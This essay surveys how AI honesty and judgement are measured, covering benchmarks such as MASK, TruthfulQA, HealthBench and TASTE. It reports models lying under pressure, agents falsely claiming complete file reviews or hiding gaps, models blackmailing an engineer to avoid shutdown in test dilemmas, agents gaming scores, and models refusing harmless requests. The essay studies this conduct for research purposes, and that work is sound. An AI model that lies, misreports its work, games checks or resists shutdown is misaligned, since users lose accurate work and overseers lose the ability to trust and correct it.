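On several measures, AI systems have become more honest. The leading net score on AA-Omniscience rose from barely above 0 in November 2025 to 54 in the latest version, even though its questions are harder. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and that training on human feedback has helped. The most heavily trained models plainly aren't the least honest, as we would expect them to be if scoring accuracy and approval steadily eroded honesty.

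Part of this improvement, however, comes from greater knowledge. A model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer occasions to guess, so its net score rises even if it still guesses whenever it lacks the answer. The hallucination rate better isolates how a model responds in those cases, and ability is a poor predictor of it. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the October 2026 results, yet it gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about one ninth for Gemini 4 Carbon. When Fable 5.1 gave an answer, it was right about 76% of the time, compared with about 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

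The hallucination rate has its own faults as a measure of honesty. A model with only 1 billion parameters once had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question. A very knowledgeable model fails only on the hardest questions, where a false answer may be an honest mistake. Users also care about the total number of errors, and by that standard Fable 5.1 is far better than GPT-5.5 was. But people have less reason to check for errors as they become rarer.

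Whether honesty would have improved faster under different scoring is harder to establish. Moon's experiments offer a partial answer, because the developers of the four open models released versions from successive stages of training. The first stage trains a model to imitate good answers, and the next trains it towards answers that a judge preferred. The gap by which the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 9 percentage points after the second stage. This is what one would expect if judges prefer confident answers, but other things also changed between the stages, and Moon treats the comparison as observational.

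OpenAI was well placed to make a cleaner comparison in April 2025, because it routinely tests training changes one at a time before combining them. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself, but the tests did not measure sycophancy.

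## What happens to honesty when it gets a score of its own?

Honesty has at least four parts that a test could measure. Honest speakers don't say things they believe are false, don't mislead by choosing which truths to tell, admit uncertainty, and report their own failures. Someone can do well on one part and badly on another. For example, a house surveyor may write only true sentences but leave a damp cellar out of the report, and a buyer who checked every sentence would find no errors.

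Existing tests of AI models cover the different parts of honesty very unevenly. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 50 benchmarks by which ways of misleading people they test. All 50 test whether a model makes things up, but only nine test whether it leaves out something relevant. Three touch on statements that are true but misleading, and none makes them its main subject.

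Shi and colleagues think difficulty explains the gap. Someone has to decide what the model should have mentioned before an omission can be marked, and a grader marking a misleading truth has to judge what a reader would conclude from it. The researchers who write these benchmarks have little obvious reason to avoid either subject, so the critics of outcome-based education seem to be right about this case, where the parts of honesty hardest to score get the fewest tests.

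A benchmark can also reduce honesty to the part it scores. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes Dutch-language tests of honesty and other values for models that governments might use. A grader model checks whether the tested model admits its limitations instead of making up an answer. A model could pass that test and still tell a citizen about only one of the two benefits they could claim.

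Clear definitions would make this kind of narrowing easier to notice. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only about two in five benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. Tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, often involved disputed ideas such as "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues recommend that designers say which aspects of a quality their test leaves out, and measure the quality's components separately. For honesty, that would mean publishing several scores, which would make it harder for a company to present its best score as a measure of honesty overall.

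### TruthfulQA and the problem of knowledge

For *TruthfulQA*, an influential early test in this area, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried the first batch on OpenAI's GPT-3 and threw out the questions it consistently answered correctly. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

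Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass, while the largest gave the answer "seven years of bad luck". One likely reason is that larger models were better at learning what people write, including their superstitions.

Lin and colleagues set out to measure truthfulness, which they defined as not asserting anything false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by this definition, so they also scored whether answers were informative. The best model's answers were both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the human participant. Lin and colleagues added that it would be hard to establish whether a model "knows" a true answer that it fails to give. This matters for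 honesty because a model that says coughing stops heart attacks, having learned it from the web, is mistaken but isn't lying.

Within a few years, more capable models were doing better on TruthfulQA, and the test had become a poor way to tell honesty from knowledge. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave 26 chat models a general ability score based on twelve standard tests, including mathematics and medical questions. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. For TruthfulQA the correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The average correlation between the ability tests was only about 0.68. A developer could therefore train a more knowledgeable model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as an improvement in safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

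The correlation might also exist because models really do become more truthful as they become more able. But the same study found that sycophancy scores got worse as ability rose (a correlation of −0.67), so ability didn't improve every part of honesty.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Ren, Basart and colleagues looked at two common measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the other, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives its confidence as 90%, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But on a simple version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the formula also rewards accuracy. A reader who treated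 this score as a measure of honesty would wrongly conclude that the less accurate model was less honest.

Desai and colleagues later classed TruthfulQA as a test of knowledge. They also found that how benchmarks were scored was a better predictor of whether their results would agree than what they were meant to measure. Benchmarks that used a model grader tended to rank models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different things. Tests of candour often need a grader, so part of their score may reflect a style of answer that graders rate highly rather than candour.

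### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from knowledge by asking each model about the same fact with and without a reason to lie. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs. The researchers use "belief" to mean an answer that a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to say otherwise.

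Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact that someone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. **Elicit the belief.** The evaluator asks a neutral question three times, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers are inconsistent, the evaluator records that the model has no belief, and nothing it says about that fact can count as a lie.
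2. **Apply pressure.** The model receives a request that gives it a reason to say something false. For instance, its instructions might make it a charity's press officer and tell it to reassure donors about a fact that isn't reassuring.
3. **Compare.** A model grader works out what each answer says about the fact, and a program compares the statement under pressure with the belief. If they contradict each other, the model has lied. A vague reply such as "some people say" counts as evasion.

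The program separately compares the belief with the truth to measure accuracy. Suppose a model believes that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. If the model says 1931 under pressure, it is honest but wrong. If it says 1932 because that date suits its instructions, it has lied, even though the statement is true.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes several kinds of pressure, including asking the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, to invent statistics, and to stand by something false it said earlier.

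Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lie rates they listed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of examples, because models also evaded many questions. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). MASK therefore measured something that TruthfulQA largely did not.

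The researchers also checked the automated scoring against human labels for 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. They then asked GPT-4o a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure to lie, and its account of whether it had lied matched the automated verdict in 83.6% of clear cases. That is reassuring, although a model that has just lied may also misreport whether it lied.

MASK deliberately covers only outright falsehoods, not lies of omission. Its honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model can raise it by dodging questions, much as a model could raise its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA by answering "No comment". In some examples the model also writes false material for other people to use, which some would call obeying a bad instruction rather than lying. Ghostwriting a dishonest speech is wrong, but not in quite the same way as lying to the client.

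Later results are mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with MASK's design, with about 83% "yielding to external pressure". It also reports that neither larger scale nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty, and that model families differed widely. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK in April 2026. If Anthropic used the original honesty score, this is a big improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4% little more than a year earlier. The improvement might mean that Claude now lies much less, that Anthropic's training included requests like those in MASK, 1,000 of which are public, or both.

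### Whether agents report unfinished work

MASK also doesn't test whether a model reports its own failures, which matters more as people let AI agents work for hours unsupervised. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models long but feasible jobs, such as checking every file of a payments program before its release. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. Nobody pressured the agents or told them to lie, and the prompt asked them to explain what their review had covered.

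The researchers had a record of every file that reached the model, so they didn't have to guess at a belief or an intention. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of reviews. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the final report misled the user, either by claiming that the review was complete or by not mentioning the gap.

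The table shows how five of the models reported their incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews (of 100) | Claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |

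A test that counted only false statements, as MASK does, would make Grok 4.6 look by far the most honest of the five models. When omissions also count, Grok misled users in about 76% of its incomplete reviews, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 59%. Leaving omissions out of an honesty test can therefore change how models rank as well as how honest they appear overall.

The false reports also hid problems in the files. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects there, and agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

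Claude Fable 5's reports on the file reviews were misleading in 40 of 100 runs. This is surprising because Anthropic's system card had found only 4.6% of the model's summaries of its own coding work to be dishonest. Both figures can be right, since the tasks and definitions differ. An agent may also lose track of what it has read, which is more carelessness than dishonesty. But a customer who took 4.6% as the chance of a misleading report would have badly underestimated the risk in this kind of work.

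### Does training towards a score produce the quality?

A developer who has a test can train a model to do well on it. The clearest experiment on the effects of such training covers serious misconduct in general, not just dishonesty. Anthropic had found that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares several ways of training older Claude models not to behave like this.

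They first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI system behaved well, but this reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. Misconduct fell to about 3% when they used examples in which the AI system also explained the ethical reasons for its choice. Yet training directly on situations like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky, because it makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. Koretz found something similar in the American district where pupils learned to do well on one mathematics test at the expense of another.

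Training carried over much better when the examples showed a user facing an ethical dilemma and the model giving advice, so that the model never faced the dilemma itself. With about 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of these examples, the researchers matched their best result on the test, which had taken about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misconduct on the test was 19%.

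The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large collection of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. These results give good reason to doubt that a model can only learn how to pass the test. But they come from one company's models and training methods, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

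Earlier training also affects what a model learns from an example. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A developer who checked only whether each model had learned to copy the examples could miss that difference.

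*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), is more encouraging about training towards scores. They had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. For each failure, an agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again. The method had to improve three to five benchmarks together. Chen and colleagues combined the results so that a method with no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

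They measured a method's success by how much it closed the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For a model that began at 50%, closing 82% of the gap would mean reaching 91%. The best methods closed 82% for deception, 40% for hallucination, 39% for concealing uncertainty and 26% for sycophancy. The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Selected methods also helped in open-ended audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

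Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that human researchers' ideas closed 20% of the gap for deception, far less than the agents' methods did. The comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

The studies by Kutasov and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to. Direct training carried over badly when it copied one type of situation, while the agents had to satisfy several different benchmarks at once, and this variety probably explains part of the difference. Model size might also explain some of it, since a small model with obvious faults may be easier to improve than a large one that a company has already trained for safety.

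Chen and colleagues also found and excluded cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, imitated the benchmark in their training data, or hid a step that broke the rules. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact in which models sometimes cheated brazenly when told to raise a score, and the scores often failed to reflect the intent of the task. Where no benchmark can show whether a method works, people have to rely more on what the agents report. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could then persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work.

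Kutasov and colleagues also warn against reading too much into good scores. Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model trained with their broader methods, showed no misconduct on the tests of fictional dilemmas. But they say their audits can't rule out situations where the model would take catastrophic action on its own. They also say the methods alone are not enough to align a model, and they don't believe the methods would make a model less likely to learn to game its rewards if its training encouraged it to.

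### A distortion, or a first step?

A critic could fairly say that each of these scores replaced honesty with something easier to measure. TruthfulQA rewarded knowledge, and MASK rewards a model for not contradicting itself under pressure. But each partial test also gave researchers something definite to criticise, which they wouldn't have had if everyone had agreed that honesty couldn't be measured. *Safetywashing* exposed the problem with TruthfulQA in July 2024, and eight months later a group that included several of the same researchers published MASK. The file-review test now covers omissions and unfinished work, which MASK leaves out.

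Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests are a similar case. A model can do very well on these by refusing almost everything, so researchers wrote other tests that penalise models for refusing harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other. Neither score is a good guide alone, but developers can use both to tell caution from mere unhelpfulness.

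Better tests don't automatically replace worse ones. Ren, Basart and colleagues complained that prominent developers used part of the BBQ bias test to measure safety, although its designers had included that part only for comparison. Desai and colleagues found that companies were still relying on BBQ two years later. A partial score does most of its harm when a company treats it as a measure of the whole quality and stops checking for what it misses. The harm Kutasov and colleagues describe is also false reassurance, since they don't report that training on test-like cases made the model behave worse elsewhere.

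The file-review test is informative now partly because developers have had little time to train agents for it, just as pupils have had no reason to prepare for PISA's creativity test. The lenient rule in the file-review test would be easy to exploit. If a developer rewarded agents for covering every file, an agent could learn to open each one, read a single line and truthfully report that it had opened them all. The agent would get a perfect score, but the user would not know that nobody had read the code.

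## Can good judgement be scored?

A good code reviewer checking a payments program might spend an hour on the file that issues refunds and a minute on the one that sets the colour of the buttons. Dividing the time well takes judgement, which here means deciding what matters, weighing considerations when no rule ranks them, and knowing when work is good enough.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. But rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from obeying a bad rule. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might learn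 to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the people it talks to.

Judgement of this kind cannot be checked by counting broken rules, so Anthropic's system cards rely heavily on model graders. In the automated audit that tracks sycophancy and evasiveness, one model plays the user in a long conversation and another scores the transcript. The grader therefore needs good judgement itself, and that judgement also has to be tested.

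Developers want models with good judgement because customers pay for it. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as better at making decisions when instructions are ambiguous. Two months later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the successor model had very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He said it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, and was very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. These are one writer's impressions, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

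Evaluators have built many tests of judgement since 2025, which suggests that goals don't disappear just because they are hard to score. The tests use automatic checks, rubrics, or experts who read the work, and the results can differ sharply.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is the easiest place to compare an automatic check with an expert's opinion. Programmers write tests that run code and check whether it behaves correctly. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether others can understand the code and build on it.

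In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff then read the code and concluded that the projects could not have accepted any of it as it stood. Code that worked still had problems such as missing documentation, too few tests of its own, or poor style. METR estimated that a programmer would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a change that had passed the tests.

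METR followed this in 2026 with a larger study of the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and said which they would accept. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the scores based on the maintainers' reviews were on average about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores.

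The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because a human programmer can revise a rejected change and these agents could not. The models were also older than those now on sale. But the studies show that, although a failed test is usually a good reason to reject a change, the automatic score leaves out most of what a maintainer must decide about a change that passes.

### Turning judgement into points

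Many tasks have no equivalent of a software test. Liu, Ho and colleagues complain in *LifeSciBench* that most biology benchmarks use narrow knowledge questions, although real research is often ambiguous. They had experts write 750 tasks that were more realistic. Graders often mark such work with a rubric, which breaks an expert's idea of a good answer into items worth points.

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, is a well-documented example. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 doctors helped build it. Each conversation has its own rubric, with items worth anything from −10 to 10 points. A model grader marks which items a reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those items, divided by the total for all the positive items in the rubric.

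Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a high fever. A rubric might give 10 points for advising urgent care, 5 for asking the baby's age and 5 for plain language, and deduct 8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. A reply that advises urgent care in plain language but recommends aspirin would get 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of 20, or 35%.

A rubric does contain judgement, because the points record how much a doctor thinks each item matters. But the doctor makes that judgement before seeing the reply, so a model that noticed something important that no doctor had listed would get no points for it. Adding up points also lets good items make up for a disastrous one, even though many doctors would give the reply with the aspirin a zero. Ewell's worry about fractionation, that assessors who score separate pieces can miss the integrated ability, also applies here.

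OpenAI found that the model grader agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the grader can determine whether a reply meets an item. It doesn't show that the doctors chose the right items or gave them the right weights.

### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argued for a more subjective approach. Evaluators would pick tasks that people regularly do at work, see how well AI does them, and check again as models improve. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried it on his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task.

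That autumn, Epoch expanded the idea by having six models attempt 11 tasks in five areas of its work, including graphic design, short research reports and experimental design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

Epoch also used a rubric, but its items were the standards Epoch applies to its own employees' work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They warned against reading this as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier items. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it.

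One of the failures shows what an expert reader adds. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced results would have passed it, but someone who knew the field would ask why so many answers were blank.

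*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's own Capabilities Index. That index, which is built from benchmark scores, did not reflect a difference that was obvious to people who had to use the work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which seriously limits their ability to judge when work is good enough.

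No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes them look unready. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also a narrow basis for conclusions about work in general.

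The models rank in a different order on another test of realistic work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers, although they found it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. Their ranking and Epoch's can both be right, so a buyer still has to judge which set of tasks is more like the buyer's own work.

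### Choosing between research proposals

The tests described so far measure judgement through finished work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests it directly by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Anthropic, where two of the paper's three authors work, may need AI to do much of this research if AI development speeds up, and a poor choice of project can waste months.

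They built the test in stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss.
2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They also said how confident they were.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
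4. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear.

This left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. The best of the 19 models they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

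Even the 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, and if all 19 models had been guessing independently, the best would typically have scored close to 60%. One good reason to think Fable 5 did better than guessing is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. More time also raised its score by the same amount when it had to score each proposal alone. No other model improved in both formats.

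The models were especially weak at comparing proposals that answered the same question. The instructions asked raters not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often did. Hiding the question improved their results on these 18 pairs by 17 points. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69% right on the other 74 pairs, where the proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 got about a quarter of the 18 right, much worse than chance.

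Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test with three of them in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Random guessing would score near 50%, so a score clearly below that would suggest a consistent preference for something the researchers disliked.

*rTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents' judgement of their own ideas. Each agent read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and picked one. There was no evidence that the experiment it picked was better than the one it had written first.

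### How much do the experts agree?

The 77% describes a carefully selected set of pairs. Before the selection, the researchers hardly agreed at all.

| Judgements compared | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| Same question, before discussion, any confidence | 53% |
| Same question, after discussion, any confidence | 49% |
| Same question, after discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| As above, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |
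| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

Discussion alone did not improve agreement. It rose only among researchers who still felt strongly confident afterwards, and the 83% figure is based on just 19 comparisons. The researchers were choosing between proposals that the same model had written in answer to the same question, much as a supervisor would if an AI system suggested several projects. On most of these choices, one expert's view predicted another's about as well as a coin toss. Vermont's portfolio raters had also agreed poorly on open-ended work.

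This makes the target itself uncertain. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each researcher independently finds it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

q² + (1 − q)²

If this equals 0.77, q is about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match the recorded preferences 87% of the time, because the other 13% would be the researchers' mistakes. For the unselected rate of 53%, q is about 0.62. The real labels are probably somewhat better than this calculation suggests, because the researchers who made them felt sure of their choices and the people checking them often did not.

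The calculation also assumes that a right answer exists. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 37% of cases the cause was a misreading, a confusing text, an unclear link to the question, or one researcher's ignorance of earlier work. More time and better writing would remove many of these. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work, and running the experiment could settle the matter. But in 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Weighing these is what judgement is for, and there may be no fact that would show one researcher to be wrong.

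A single agreement score treats all of these alike, penalising a model both for misreading a proposal and for giving novelty more weight than a particular researcher did. Evaluators could report the kinds of disagreement separately, though with 92 pairs each group would be very small. They could also keep contested pairs in the test and ask the model to predict how experts will divide. That would reward a model for recognising a hard choice, which is part of good judgement.

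### Judges who agree with each other

Agreement with experts is a stand-in for the real goal, such as useful research or patients who recover. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) studied a case where both were measured. They gave 16 models transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools and asked them to rate seven aspects of the teaching. Trained experts had already rated videos of the same lessons. Hardy and Kim also had estimates of how much more or less each teacher's class had learned over the year than expected from the pupils' earlier results.

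The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. Those whose ratings were closer to the experts' were not consistently better at identifying the classes that learned most, and many were worse. The models' combined votes matched learning even less well. Hardy and Kim attribute much of this to the models' training text, which is similar across models and contains very little real classroom talk.

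The study measures learning by test scores, so it has the limits Jackson found in such scores and might miss a lesson that made children more persistent. The models also did not have the pictures. Even so, the study is a reason for caution about using several model graders as a panel, since graders that share a mistaken idea of good teaching can agree with each other and still be wrong.

Researchers who study judgement in science have tried to score it against later events instead of opinions. *TastyBench* tests how well models predict which papers will gain citations fastest. It uses citations partly because counting them doesn't require paying an expert. But work that many others can reuse tends to be cited more, so a paper that persuaded people to abandon a hopeless method might save years of effort and gain few citations.

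*IdeaTaste* (2026) scores models by how closely their research proposals match what researchers published the following year. It covers more than 90,000 proposals by six models in four fields. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the specific approaches that the researchers went on to use. Because this score would count a brilliant idea nobody else had as a miss, experts also compared AI proposals with the published papers without knowing which was which. The proposals with ideas that no human paper shared fared worst, so the unmatched ideas were apparently weaker. The experts were able to check the automatic score by reading far fewer than 90,000 proposals.

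### Solved problems and understanding

Mathematics may need such checks too, even though a computer can verify a proof. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, objected to the way AI companies use famous open problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' race for solutions harms mathematics.

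In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map, using a computer to check a very large number of cases. Many mathematicians were disappointed because the proof barely explained why the theorem is true. A company that counts solved problems would score such a proof as highly as one that opened up a new field, and would have no reason to spend another month looking for an explanation.

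There is also a good case against the statement. Mathematicians themselves have long given prizes, including Fields Medals, for solving famous problems, because a solution usually required new ideas. AI solutions may contain new ideas too. A correct proof also gives people something to study and simplify, which an open problem does not. Understanding is much harder to check than a proof. Popham's old complaint about undetectable aims applies here, because the signatories need some evidence of understanding before anyone can tell whether the companies are damaging it.

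Someone could gather such evidence by following AI proofs for a few years to see whether mathematicians use their methods on other problems, or whether students can explain the main idea. Either would take far longer than running a proof checker, and the results would come too late for a company choosing what to put on next month's launch page.

### What keeps experts in a test suite

Even a small amount of expert judgement takes a lot of time. The researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE* spent two and a half hours on every five questions, including discussion. With four researchers on each of the 45 questions, the total was 90 hours, or about one hour for each of the 92 pairs that remained. Even so, the rating was hurried. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.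 The same reader thought the models should have had more chance to think and been able to search the web.

Once Baig and colleagues had recorded the researchers' preferences, anyone with access could at least reuse them to test a new model in an afternoon, as Wang's rerun shows. Epoch can't reuse its experts' judgements, because every model produces new charts and reports that somebody has to read. Each round has 66 pieces of work, from six models doing 11 tasks each. Within a few weeks of the October results, both leading companies had released newer models and Epoch had to start again.

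Stored judgements have a different drawback. A model trained to imitate them may pick up habits such as favouring a particular researcher's preferred technique. Baig and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they showed models examples of the researchers' preferences. Fresh reading is harder to exploit because the reader can notice a trick that nobody has seen before.

Speed matters most in training, where a developer may need to score many thousands of answers a day. No group of experts can do that, so the developer has to use automatic checks or a model grader. Experts can still read a small random sample and measure how far the grader's marks differ from theirs, as METR did with software. But the gap can widen as the model in training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so the experts have to keep reading new samples throughout training.

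## How does AI evaluation differ from school assessment?

School test results change teaching only when people act on them. For example, a head teacher might read the scores and move half an hour from science to reading, and a teacher then decides how to use the extra time. An AI developer can have a program score a model's answers and adjust the model straight away, without anyone reading the answers. This and several other differences could make schools a poor guide to AI, though their effects aren't all in the same direction.

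| | In schools | In AI development | Crowding out in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scores take effect | Teachers and officials respond to them | Training can use them to change the model directly | More likely |
| Who chooses the test | Often a government | Often the company whose model takes it | More likely |
| Adding a test | Uses class time | Takes nothing from the model | Less likely |
| Repeating a test | Pupils remember the questions | The same model can start afresh | Less likely |
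| Who notices unscored faults | Teachers and parents | Millions of users and outside evaluators | Less likely |
| Commitment to unscored goals | Many teachers have it | People disagree about whether models can | Uncertain |

### Training on checkable answers

Developers often train models on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the program usually compares a mathematical answer with the correct one, runs code against tests, verifies a formal proof, looks up a fact in a database or checks who won a game.

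In a common version of the method, the model writes several answers to the same problem. Suppose it writes eight and two are right. The program gives those two a score of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes answers like the two that scored above average more likely and answers like the other six less likely. If all eight are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers can also add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier version of itself.

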